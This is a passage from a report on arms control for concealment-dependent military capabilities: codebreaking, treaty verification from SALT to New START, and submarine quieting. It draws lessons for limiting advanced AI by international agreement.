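# Arms control for weapons that depended on concealment, and what carries over to advanced AI

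## Why secret capabilities are hard to limit by agreement

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. The best-known agreements cover objects that outsiders can see and count, such as the battleships of the 1920s and the missile silos of the 1970s. A government that accepts a limit wants to know whether the other side is keeping to it. It can look from outside with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which diplomats call national technical means, or it can ask to send inspectors.

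Some capabilities are hard to limit by agreement because compliance is hard to check. Over the past century, governments have tried to restrain biological weapons, cyber operations, quiet submarines and signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Each loses value when a rival learns too much about it, or is easy to hide among civilian activity, or both. Advanced AI has the same features. Companies and armies can run it on the same kinds of chips, and anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model.

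### Concealment and camouflage

A concealment-dependent capability is one whose military value falls sharply once a rival learns its details. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call such capabilities clandestine and contrast them with a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it. A clandestine capability may stop working altogether. One of their examples is the reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these techniques exploit, it could fix them, leaving the techniques with little or no value. Austin Long made the same distinction in an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). He said that secrecy helps almost any military operation, but that the usefulness of a capability that relies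 on an enemy's weakness "may go to zero" once the enemy finds and fixes the weakness.

How fast a secret capability loses its value once revealed depends on how quickly the rival can fix the weakness it exploits. A software company can patch a flaw by changing a few lines of code, while a navy whose submarines are too loud has to build different submarines. Changing a large military's ciphers and procedures falls somewhere in between. Green and Long (2020) found in *Conceal or Reveal* that governments sometimes show a rival such a capability on purpose, mostly when they can duplicate it or doubt that the rival can respond.

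How easily a weapon can be hidden is separate from whether it depends on staying hidden. Biological weapons are easy to hide because the technology is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. A plant that grows microbes for vaccines has much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons, and no satellite can tell the two apart. Yet a biological weapon still infects people after the enemy learns of it. The enemy can stock vaccines and drugs, but this takes time, and the stocks may not cover the agent in question. A ballistic missile submarine, which carries long-range nuclear missiles, is easy to recognize, and outsiders can count the hulls as the shipyards launch them. But its value depends on nobody knowing where it is once it dives.

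| Capability | After a rival learns the details | Resemblance to civilian activity |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw unknown to those who could fix it (a zero-day vulnerability) | The maker patches it, sometimes within days, and the attack fails on every patched machine | Very close: security firms use the same skills and tools to test their clients' systems |
| Broken cipher | The rival replaces the cipher and the intercepts become unreadable, though replacement across a whole military is slow and costly | Close: the work goes on in ordinary offices and computer halls |
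| Quiet submarine | A rival that knows its noise signature can search for it and follow it; a quieter design takes years | Slight: the hull is large and few shipyards can build one |
| Biological weapon | The agent still works, while the rival prepares medical defences | Very close: the production site can pass for a vaccine plant |

If a capability is easy to hide, a rival cannot tell whether a state is complying with an agreement to limit it. Proving compliance can also destroy what the agreement allowed the state to keep, if the capability depends on concealment. For example, a country that promised to hold no more than fifty unpatched software flaws would struggle to prove the number without revealing the flaws, which would then soon be patched.

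Disclosure here means giving access to a capability or its details to a rival, or to an inspector from whom the rival can learn. A government's closed briefing to its own legislature's intelligence committee does not count.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arming is expensive and often produces an outcome that rivals could have negotiated for less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states still seldom agree to stop. They considered fear of cheating an incomplete answer, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. Using a game-theoretic model of two states, they argued that agreements are rare because inspection has its own drawbacks.

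Suppose one state might arm and another monitors it, and the two dispute a set of issues worth 1 in each period. In every period the monitoring state either takes a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or offers a settlement. The arming state chooses whether to stay closed or open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds in that period, the monitoring state learns of the new weapons and has to offer better terms from then on. If it fails, the monitoring state may still notice the attempt, and is more likely to if the arming state is open.

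Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests in arms, and the monitoring state tolerates this, goes to war, or arms in response. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that the arming state stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. It is not trying to hide the arming, which both sides expect anyway.

A closed deal is an agreement that each side checks with its own intelligence, without the other's cooperation. The arming state refrains from investing and gets better terms in return. If the monitoring state catches it investing, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal. Nothing in the definition calls for a signed text, so a tacit bargain counts as well. A closed deal is possible if and only if

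δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where

- δ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that measures how much a state values the next period relative to the present one;
- λ is the probability that one period's investment in arms succeeds;
- τ is the probability that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the surplus from the deal: the total value of the dispute over all periods, 1/(1 − δ), minus what the two sides would get between them without a deal;
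- k is the cost of one period's investment;
- W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons;
- V is what the arming state gets if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what a cheater stands to lose. The monitoring state can offer at most the whole surplus S in return for compliance, since it would do better without a deal if it offered more. The cheater loses that benefit if its investment succeeds, because the success becomes known, or if the investment fails and the monitoring state notices. The total probability of these two outcomes is λ + τ(1 − λ).

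Invented numbers can illustrate the condition. Let δ be 0.95, so that the whole dispute is worth 20. Let S be 2, k be 0.1 and W − V be 10, so that successful arming would win half of everything at stake and a deal would save a tenth of it. If arming succeeds with probability 0.1 per period, the temptation is 0.85, and the monitoring state must detect a failed attempt with a probability of about 0.39. If the success probability is 0.2, the temptation is 1.8 and the required detection probability is about 0.93. At 0.3, the temptation is 2.75, which exceeds the 1.9 the cheater would lose if detection were certain. No level of detection is enough once the success probability exceeds about 0.21.

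That last case falls outside the range for which Coe and Vaynman derived their general results. They assume periods so short that a state can arm only a little before the other side can react, so both λ and k should be small. At a success rate of 0.3, a state can often finish the capability between one look and the next, which may be a fair picture of some cyber weapons.

The model also assumes that a newly armed state will want to reveal its strength so that it can demand better terms. This assumption is a poor fit for capabilities that depend on concealment, since a state that has just broken its rival's cipher has every reason to keep quiet. It might also be able to keep collecting the rewards of the deal while holding the new capability in reserve. A rough way to account for this is to drop the first λ from the left-hand side of the condition. With the same numbers, the required detection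 rate at a success rate of 0.1 then rises from 0.39 to about 0.50, and at a success rate of 0.2 even certain detection would not be enough. The original condition is therefore probably too optimistic for secret capabilities.

Lower stakes make a deal easier. If W − V were 5 instead of 10, the required detection rate at a success rate of 0.2 would drop from 0.93 to about 0.31. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons. For a state skilled in nuclear technology, a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when a hundred are allowed. They also expect warships to be easier to limit by a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar impact, since warships are large and look different from civilian ships. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which had no inspections, fit that expectation.

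### How much access is safe

If a state's own intelligence cannot reach the required level of detection, inspections might. An open deal is an agreement that the parties check through access granted by the monitored side, such as inspections or data exchange. Coe and Vaynman proved that if such access revealed only whether the state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would detect cheating at once, so the cheater would only start the arms race it would have had without a deal. Until then, both sides would save the cost of that race. Monitoring would not need to be perfect for a deal to be possible.

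Access usually does reveal more than that. Inspectors see how a base is guarded, what else stands in the hangar and which stocks have run low. The monitoring state could use this knowledge in a conflict, and the more access it has, the more tempting the conflict becomes. Coe and Vaynman call the problem the transparency–security trade-off: access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit. An open deal therefore has to meet a second condition on top of a version of the first. Write M for what the monitoring state could expect from a conflict begun while the other side is still open to its inspectors. The second condition is

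1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left-hand side adds up what each state could get by leaving the deal. The monitoring state can turn on its rival while the rival is exposed, which is worth M from the next period. The arming state can expel the inspectors, pay k and try to arm. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided. If these exits are together worth more than everything in dispute, no division of it will keep both states in the deal.

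Extending the earlier numbers shows how tight this cap may be. Suppose a conflict without inspections would destroy 2 and leave the monitoring state with 14 and the arming state with 4, and that new weapons would raise the arming state's share to 14. At a success rate of 0.1, the condition holds only if M is below about 15.1. So in a dispute worth 20, inspections that improved the monitoring state's prospects by much more than 1 would make every open deal unsafe.

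An open deal is possible if some level of openness allows enough detection to deter cheating while keeping access limited enough to be safe. If no level does both, and a closed deal is also impossible, the states will make no deal. The appendix extends the argument to two states that can both arm and monitor each other. In that case, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to rule out an agreement.

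The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what other secrets are near the thing inspectors come to see. There are few military secrets around a civilian reactor but many around a missile factory. In most of Coe and Vaynman's examples, the danger is that inspectors will learn about stocks, defences or other weapons on the same site. A capability that depends on concealment is a harder case, because the weapon a state is allowed to keep is itself the secret.

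Negotiators have sometimes reduced the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American plants. The later American proposal limited such access to one production facility and relied on a sensor that could distinguish banned missiles leaving the plant from permitted ones without revealing the permitted missiles' design. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, knowing that the inspections might miss some violations. An outside monitor that reported only whether a state was complying would in principle remove the problem. But both sides would have to keep trusting the monitor, and the CIA's reported penetration of inspection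 teams in Iraq is one reason a government might not.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on the interwar conferences, the Cold War and the American confrontation with Iraq, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Much of their evidence is officials' descriptions of what they feared from inspections. In a 1951 report, for example, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. These documents show that governments worried about the trade-off. They are weaker evidence that it led governments to refuse agreements, since the same governments had other reasons to refuse.

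AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, found only a partial link between the risk a weapon poses and the verification that states accept. The link was stronger for the number of compliance mechanisms than for the intrusiveness of inspections.

### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to identify the technologies for which the trade-off is most severe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how far military and civilian development diverge, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly a civilian version can be converted. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. A deal needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low,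 and monitoring can do more damage when integration is high, because an inspector who studies one use learns about many others.

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Cheating is visible but inspection is risky, so states rely on their own intelligence or on tightly limited access: warships, aircraft, submarines |
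| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Cheating is hard to see but inspection is tolerable: nuclear technology | The "dead zone", where both problems are severe: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, and found almost no agreements on those in the dead zone. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a ban without verification. They attribute it partly to the US government's belief that the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating, or, in the earlier model's terms, that W − V was small.

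The two theories share an author, so they are not independent, and they disagree about at least one case. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but reached the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962. The problem then was that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By 1971 the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Better satellites and more distinguishable missiles would both raise τ, but a state can improve its sensors by itself, whereas distinguishability depends on how the other side builds and bases its weapons.

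In the appendix to *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same marks: military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and the technology is niche in the military but widespread in the economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections and the biological ban has none. The two variables alone would not have predicted this difference, which Vaynman and Volpe plausibly attribute to the industries. Chemical companies were used to regulation and had few valuable secrets left, while biotechnology firms guarded their research closely and fought inspections.

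The data also leave out half of this subject. Vaynman and Volpe count only weapons and the platforms that carry them, so they exclude codebreaking as a support function and stealth measures as enhancements. They include submarines as vessels that outsiders can count, but don't include the technology that makes them quiet. They note that no agreement has ever limited most of these excluded technologies, but that states had little interest in restraining many of them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it deserves.

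They expected AI to fall into the dead zone. Any signs of military purpose would be hidden in the code, and the technology would spread through so much of the economy and the armed forces that states would refuse to expose it. They advised managing what states do with the technology, since the effects of its use are easier to observe than its possession, but other states can then respond only after the damage is done. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that states may also lack a motive to agree. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might end in one side's lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. In Coe and Vaynman's condition, that prospect would make W − V very large.

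### When a restraint counts as having worked

A treaty can stay in force while its parties cheat, and a state can give up a weapon it never wanted. Coe and Vaynman exclude the second case by assuming that the arming state would find it worthwhile to arm without a deal. A historian cannot make that assumption, because some of the most impressive renunciations may have required very little sacrifice.

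In this report, a restraint worked if the parties behaved differently than they probably would have without it, later evidence supports this, and the change lasted. Judging the first condition requires a comparison. The interwar naval treaties offer a good one because spending on large warships fell for over a decade while the same powers went on arming in other ways. Most other cases have no such comparison, so the judgement has to rest on the plans, budgets and stated intentions of the time. How long a change must last depends on the capability, because a two-year pause matters for a fleet that takes a decade to build but means very little for a hacking unit that can resume work in an afternoon.

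Later evidence means archives, defectors, leaks and forensic data such as traces of an attack on a computer network. Neither the parties' own statements nor their rivals' suspicions carry much weight. Iraq is an example of both problems. It hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, until a family quarrel drove Saddam Hussein's son-in-law to defect. American officials later took its obstruction of inspectors as proof of weapons it no longer had.

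This test has an unavoidable bias. Successful secret cheating leaves no record, so we know only of violations that somebody bungled, betrayed or confessed, and the list of restraints that worked is probably too long. The error is probably largest for recent cyber operations and signals intelligence, where the files remain closed and few insiders have talked. A clean record is stronger evidence of compliance where people with access have had the time and a motive to reveal cheating.

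## Codebreaking and treaties, 1921 to 1991

No arms control treaty between rival powers has limited codebreaking or any other interception of signals, but interception shaped several of these treaties. Negotiators used it to learn how much the other side would concede, and governments later relied on it to check that the other side was complying.

### Battleships without inspectors

The Washington Naval Conference opened in November 1921, when the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large battle fleets. The following February, five powers signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers, the size of each ship and the calibre of its guns. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Each government used its spies and the newspapers to check that the others were complying with the two treaties.

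The British Admiralty thought it could detect major violations of naval limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite an official who wrote in 1921 that the Admiralty would soon hear "from one source or another" if anybody started to build a battleship or a submarine. In a 1932 memorandum, the Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships and the size of their guns, since nobody could seriously doubt the facts. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so a rival had time to respond. The Admiralty admitted that it might miss a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but expected to notice a large excess.

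The Admiralty was right about the number of ships but too confident about their guns. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers of the 1930s were well over the 8,500 tons Japan had declared, the kind of small violation the Admiralty expected to miss. After the treaties lapsed, Japan built the battleships Yamato and Musashi behind screens. American intelligence knew the ships existed but underestimated their size and guns until well into the Pacific war.

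Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because a country could quickly turn civilians into soldiers and airliners into bombers. British officials pointed out that conscription would let France draft skilled mechanics from every trade into its air force in an emergency, without paying to train them in peacetime. They also saw only a "narrow line" between commercial and military aviation. Even good photographs of a rival's air bases would have revealed little about its reserves or how many aircraft its factories could build in a war.

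Inspectors might have filled the gap. The Treaty of Versailles had put Germany under intrusive Allied supervision, and British and French officials in the early 1920s believed it worked. They were probably too optimistic, since the German army soon moved some of its forbidden flying training to a secret base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Still, France would not limit its army or air force without similar inspections, and Britain refused to be inspected.

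The Admiralty objected to inspection more because of its stores than its ships. It warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had run down. Some were dangerously low, which the government could tolerate only because other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925, and the French would have valued that guarantee less if they had known how low British stocks were. American officials likewise feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

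Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference records for the idea that the powers limited battleships simply because they regarded them as offensive weapons. Delegates did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each government described the ones it relied on most as defensive.

### Reading Japan's instructions

The hardest question at the Washington conference was the ratio between the American and Japanese fleets. The Americans wanted Japan to have six tons of capital ships for every ten of theirs, and Japan wanted seven. The final treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons, so the difference came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

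Japan's delegates received their instructions in coded telegrams, which a small office in New York was reading. The State Department and the army had funded this office, the Cipher Bureau, since 1919, for no more than about $50,000 a year. Its head, Herbert Yardley, was a former State Department code clerk. He paid his staff in cash from a secret payroll and obtained copies of foreign telegrams from the commercial telegraph companies. In July 1919 he promised to break Japan's diplomatic code within a year, although neither he nor anyone on his staff knew Japanese. Five months later he had worked out enough of the code to be sure of his solution, and in February 1920 the bureau translated its first Japanese message.

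On 28 November 1921, Tokyo authorised Admiral Kato, the head of its delegation, to accept a ratio of ten to six if pressed, because it wanted to avoid a clash with Britain and especially with America. Yardley's bureau had translated the message by 2 December, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history by the National Security Agency (NSA). Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, only had to keep pressing, and Japan soon gave way. The NSA gives the final ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Yardley had a staff of fourteen, and the U.S. Army puts their output over those few months at nearly 5,000 deciphered or translated messages.

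The telegram's effect is uncertain. Tokyo had already decided to yield if pressed, and Hughes might have pressed anyway. Without the telegram, though, he would have had to worry that Japan might walk out, and he could well have settled for something between six and seven. The intercepts helped set the terms of the treaty. The treaty could do without inspectors because the ships were visible, and the intercepts had no bearing on that.

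### The closing of the Cipher Bureau

In 1929 the United States stopped reading other countries' diplomatic telegrams. The State Department withdrew its funding from the Cipher Bureau from 1 November, and the bureau could not survive without it. The usual account is that Henry Stimson, the new Secretary of State, considered the work unethical, and later writers credit him with the remark that gentlemen do not read each other's mail. Yardley came to believe that President Hoover had given the order, because a journalist he never named had told him so. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* does not settle whether Hoover did.

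This was unilateral restraint, but much less than Stimson's supposed remark suggests. A budget cut in 1924 had already reduced the bureau to six people, and the telegraph companies had become reluctant to hand over copies. The army was also planning to move its codebreaking to its Signal Corps, and the first known letter on the subject dates from 18 March 1929, ten days before Stimson took office. In October William Friedman, who headed the corps' code section, went to New York to take over Yardley's files, and a new Signal Intelligence Service grew out of them. The army resumed codebreaking in 1932, at first part-time. The navy had apparently carried on throughout, since it complained in October 1931 that it had just lost access to a foreign navy's messages.

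The closure therefore interrupted American work on diplomatic codes for about three years. No rival reciprocated, and probably none could have, because both the bureau and its closure were secret. British codebreakers read Japanese telegrams during the London Naval Conference of 1930, where Stimson led the American delegation.

The closure also led to a damaging leak. Yardley had no job and no pension, and in June 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which included decoded messages. Japan's Foreign Ministry asked permission to buy 138 copies to warn its embassies, and within months it began to replace its hand-operated codes with a cipher machine. The American navy estimated that reconstructing the new Japanese naval systems would take its entire codebreaking staff at least two years. The army did not start work on Japan's main diplomatic machine, which the Americans called Red,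 until 1936, but then solved it fairly quickly. Japan may have had an earlier warning, because the NSA's *Herbert O. Yardley Collection* includes papers on claims that Yardley worked for the Japanese. Even so, the episode gives a rough idea of how far exposure can set back codebreakers, since the Americans needed years to catch up.

The book caused an uproar in Japan. Newspapers wrote of treachery at the Washington Conference, and critics attacked Foreign Minister Shidehara, who had been ambassador in Washington at the time and had not changed the code. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. The book was at most a minor cause, since the Japanese navy had resented the ratio from the start, but it gave the treaty's opponents a real grievance.

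### The British–American agreement of 1946

After the Second World War, the United States and Britain formally agreed to do more signals intelligence together rather than limit it. Their representatives signed the agreement in secret on 5 March 1946, and the governments did not publish it until 2010. It provides for exchanging intercepted messages, decrypted texts and codebreaking methods. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later, and the group became known as the Five Eyes.

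The 1946 text contains no explicit promise by the members not to spy on each other, though people often assume it does. It covers work on "foreign communications", and it defines a foreign country as any country other than the United States, the British Commonwealth and the British Empire. This definition determines what the partners will share, but it does not forbid either of them to intercept the other's messages on its own.

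Better evidence of mutual restraint comes from a 2005 draft NSA directive leaked by Edward Snowden. The draft describes a common understanding, which grew out of the 1946 agreement, that the two governments would not target each other's citizens, though each kept the right to do so when its own interests required it. No public record shows how often either government has used that exception. The promise was also easy to keep, because the partners could learn much of what they wanted by asking, and a partner caught spying would have risked losing valuable intelligence.

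### Satellites and the promise not to interfere

The United States and the Soviet Union had no such trust. In 1964 Washington proposed to freeze the number of bombers, missile defences, and long- and medium-range missiles on both sides. It asked for extensive inspections, and Moscow refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials had private doubts about the inspections too. To check the re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads down through the atmosphere, Soviet inspectors might have had to see how American warheads and decoys worked. But the officials saw no way to verify the freeze without such access.

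In 1972 the two governments signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements, a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement got around the earlier problem partly by changing what the parties counted. Satellites could photograph missile silos but could not count the missiles in a warehouse, so the negotiators limited launchers, including those on submarines. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe this as a substitute for counting warheads, which were small, secret and easy to conceal.

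This deal was easier to check than the freeze because satellites had improved and Soviet missiles were easier to tell apart. The balance of forces had also changed. The freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in the number of weapons, but by 1972 it had caught up in launchers.

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on monitoring each other from outside, so they agreed not to obstruct that monitoring. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, says that each party will use its national technical means to check compliance. Neither party may interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment that impedes them. The interim agreement has the same rules. The ABM Treaty does not define national technical means, which was convenient for the United States because it did not publicly admit until 1978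 that it photographed the Soviet Union from space.

These rules placed no limit on spying, and they protected only monitoring that served the treaties and was consistent with international law. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. The parties also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where they could raise suspicions about compliance and complaints about unintended interference with monitoring.

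Coe and Vaynman treat SALT I as a closed deal, but their own examples of cooperation with monitoring include not concealing activities from the other side's intelligence, which the 1972 rules required to some extent. In their model, a promise not to conceal activities raises τ, the chance of detecting cheating. It may have little effect on M, the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, because no inspector enters the country. Such a promise is therefore an attractive compromise between no access and inspections, but only for activities that satellites or antennas can observe.

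SALT II, signed in 1979, extended the idea to the design of weapons. Under the agreed statements in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the parties would judge whether a converted bomber still counted by looking for "functionally related observable differences". These had to indicate whether the aircraft could still do a heavy bomber's job or carry long-range cruise missiles. Long-range unarmed drones needed visible features that set them apart from cruise missiles. The parties also agreed not to put shelters over missile silos if these would impede verification. How easily weapons can be told apart therefore depends partly on what states agree to build, as well as on the technology.

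### Coded missile tests

Photographs were not enough to verify every limit in SALT II. The treaty allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its launch weight or throw weight differed by more than five per cent from that of existing missiles. Throw weight is the load a missile can carry, including its warheads, its decoys and the devices that release them. A missile whose throw weight rose from 1,000 to 1,060 kilograms would therefore have counted as new, but photographs could not have shown the increase.

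The best evidence came from telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio to its engineers during a test flight. American listening posts near the Soviet border recorded these signals. Analysts could use data such as acceleration and fuel use to estimate a missile's weight and how many warheads it was designed to release.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began encrypting some of its telemetry. The 1972 agreements did not mention encryption, so the two sides could dispute whether it was ordinary military secrecy or deliberate concealment. The United States raised the matter in the consultative commission, according to the press report *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*. After Moscow turned down a milder proposal, CIA director Stansfield Turner wanted a complete ban on encryption.

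The dispute came to a head in December 1978, when Cyrus Vance, the American Secretary of State, met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva to settle the last points of SALT II. During the talks, the Soviet Union tested its heaviest missile, the SS-18, with coded telemetry. In his *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance reported telling Gromyko on 23 December that what the Soviet Union had done on 29 July would impede verification even under Moscow's preferred wording. Gromyko did not contradict him and said he would recommend a modified text to the Politburo. Carter wrote on the telegram, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

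Under the final rule, each side could encrypt telemetry except where withholding the information impeded verification of the treaty. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American who had worked on the treaty and came to oppose it called this a "Catch 22". To object to an encrypted test, the United States had to explain which measurements it was missing, and this could reveal what its listening posts picked up and what its analysts could do with it. The transparency–security trade-off usually concerns the secrets of the state under inspection, but here the monitoring state also had secrets to protect. Those secrets were more sensitive than ever after the United States lost two important listening posts in the Iranian revolution of 1979.

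The Senate never ratified SALT II, although both governments said they would respect its limits. President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists three Soviet violations that he cited: a second new missile (the SS-25), too many delivery vehicles, and the encryption of telemetry. Moscow maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile. Whether the treaty allowed it depended largely on throw weight, which encryption made harder to measure. The loosely worded rule on telemetry thus undermined the exact five per cent rule on missiles.

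### From the START I exchange to the end of New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 replaced this rule with a much stricter one. With limited exceptions, each side had to broadcast all the measurements (telemetry) from its missile flight tests without encryption. It also had to hand over recordings afterwards, with the information needed to interpret them. The National Academies write that the two sides agreed not to encrypt telemetry, a description that fits START I much better than SALT II. The data exchange and inspections together made START I an open deal.

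By then Moscow had accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and each side already knew a good deal about the other's arsenal. A government gives up little when it discloses something its rival already knows. In 1979, the two governments had signed a list of their forces that included 1,398 Soviet and 1,054 American launchers for intercontinental missiles. Each had been counting the other's silos for years, so neither gave up much by signing. Interception allowed the superpowers to make treaties without inspectors, and it probably also made them less reluctant to disclose information later.

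In these treaties both powers gave up part of their freedom to hide, but neither gave up a listening post or a codebreaking unit. Without the rule against concealment, verifying the limits on launchers would have depended on what each side failed to hide. It is harder to tell how much the promises changed behaviour. Neither side is known to have destroyed one of the other's reconnaissance satellites, but each had satellites of its own to lose and might have held back anyway. The rule against concealment was followed less well, as shown by the years of tests with encrypted telemetry.

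These treaties are no longer in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and START I expired in 2009. New START, which entered into force in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed 18 inspections a year and required data exchanges twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News in *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Russia suspended its participation in early 2023 and stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind.

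The exchange of information under New START had stopped three years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The expiry removed the last binding limits on American and Russian strategic weapons, along with the treaty's promises not to interfere with national technical means or hide weapons from them. Moscow had offered to respect the numerical limits for another year, without verification, but the two governments had not agreed on this by the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that month that no negotiations were under way.

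Both countries can still watch each other from outside, and *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that this can be quite precise. Without any inspections, American officials judged that Russia may have exceeded its warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. One of the federation's researchers has co-written a proposal for a new agreement under which each side would use satellites and other remote sensors to count the other's launchers and bombers. Each side would again need to promise not to hide them.

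## Quiet submarines and the treaties that left noise alone, 1960 to 2026

The Cold War treaties limited the number of missile submarines, which satellites could count in port or under construction. Both superpowers also spent heavily on making their own submarines quieter and hunting for the other side's, but none of the treaties limited either effort.

### How sonar finds a submarine

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, while low-frequency sound can cross an ocean. A submarine hunter can send out a pulse of sound and listen for the echo, but the pulse also warns the target. Hunters therefore rely mostly on passive sonar, which uses underwater microphones called hydrophones to pick up the noise the target makes.

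Much of that noise comes from machinery. In an ordinary nuclear submarine, pumps push coolant through the reactor while it supplies power, and gears reduce the turbines' high speed to the propeller's. Their vibrations pass through the hull into the water as steady tones at particular frequencies. The propeller adds a low tone whose frequency depends on how fast its blades turn. At higher speeds it also forms bubbles that collapse loudly, which engineers call cavitation. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, explains that the steady tones matter so much at long range because a listener can filter out all other frequencies and then has to pick out the tone from only a small part of the ocean's background noise.

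The U.S. Navy quieted its submarines mainly with the raft, a flexible platform inside the hull that reduced the machinery vibration reaching the water. The Thresher class, which entered service in 1961, carried most of its rotating machinery on one. The submarines became larger, more expensive and a few knots slower, partly because high-pressure seawater pipes now had to flex as well. To soften the blade tone, designers swept the propeller blades back so that each one passed gradually through the uneven flow behind the hull. A quiet submarine also needed well-made parts. The Gurnard, an American submarine of the 1960s, was surprisingly loud, and the navy traced the noise to many small flaws in parts from subcontractors.

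The range at which a hunter can detect a submarine follows from a simple budget. The Russian arms control analyst Eugene Miasnikov (1994), in *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea?*, used the standard equation for passive sonar:

TL = SL − NL + AG − DT

where

- TL is the transmission loss, meaning how much the sound can weaken on its way and still be detectable;
- SL is the source level, the intensity of the target's noise one metre away;
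- NL is the level of background noise at the receiver;
- AG is the array gain, the improvement from combining many hydrophones;
- DT is the detection threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio that the operator needs for a reliable detection.

All five are in decibels, a logarithmic unit in which 10 decibels mean a tenfold difference in intensity and 20 a hundredfold one. If engineers make a submarine 20 decibels quieter, the sound can afford to lose 20 decibels less on the way. What this does to the range depends on how the sound spreads. Close to the source it spreads as a sphere, and the loss over R metres is 20 log R. Further away, layers of water or the surface and the seabed often trap it, so that it spreads as a widening cylinder and the loss grows as 10 log R. Setting the difference in loss to 20 decibels gives

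- spherical spreading: 20 log (R₁/R₂) = 20, so R₁/R₂ = 10;
- cylindrical spreading: 10 log (R₁/R₂) = 20, so R₁/R₂ = 100.

The same 20 decibels therefore cut the detection range to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

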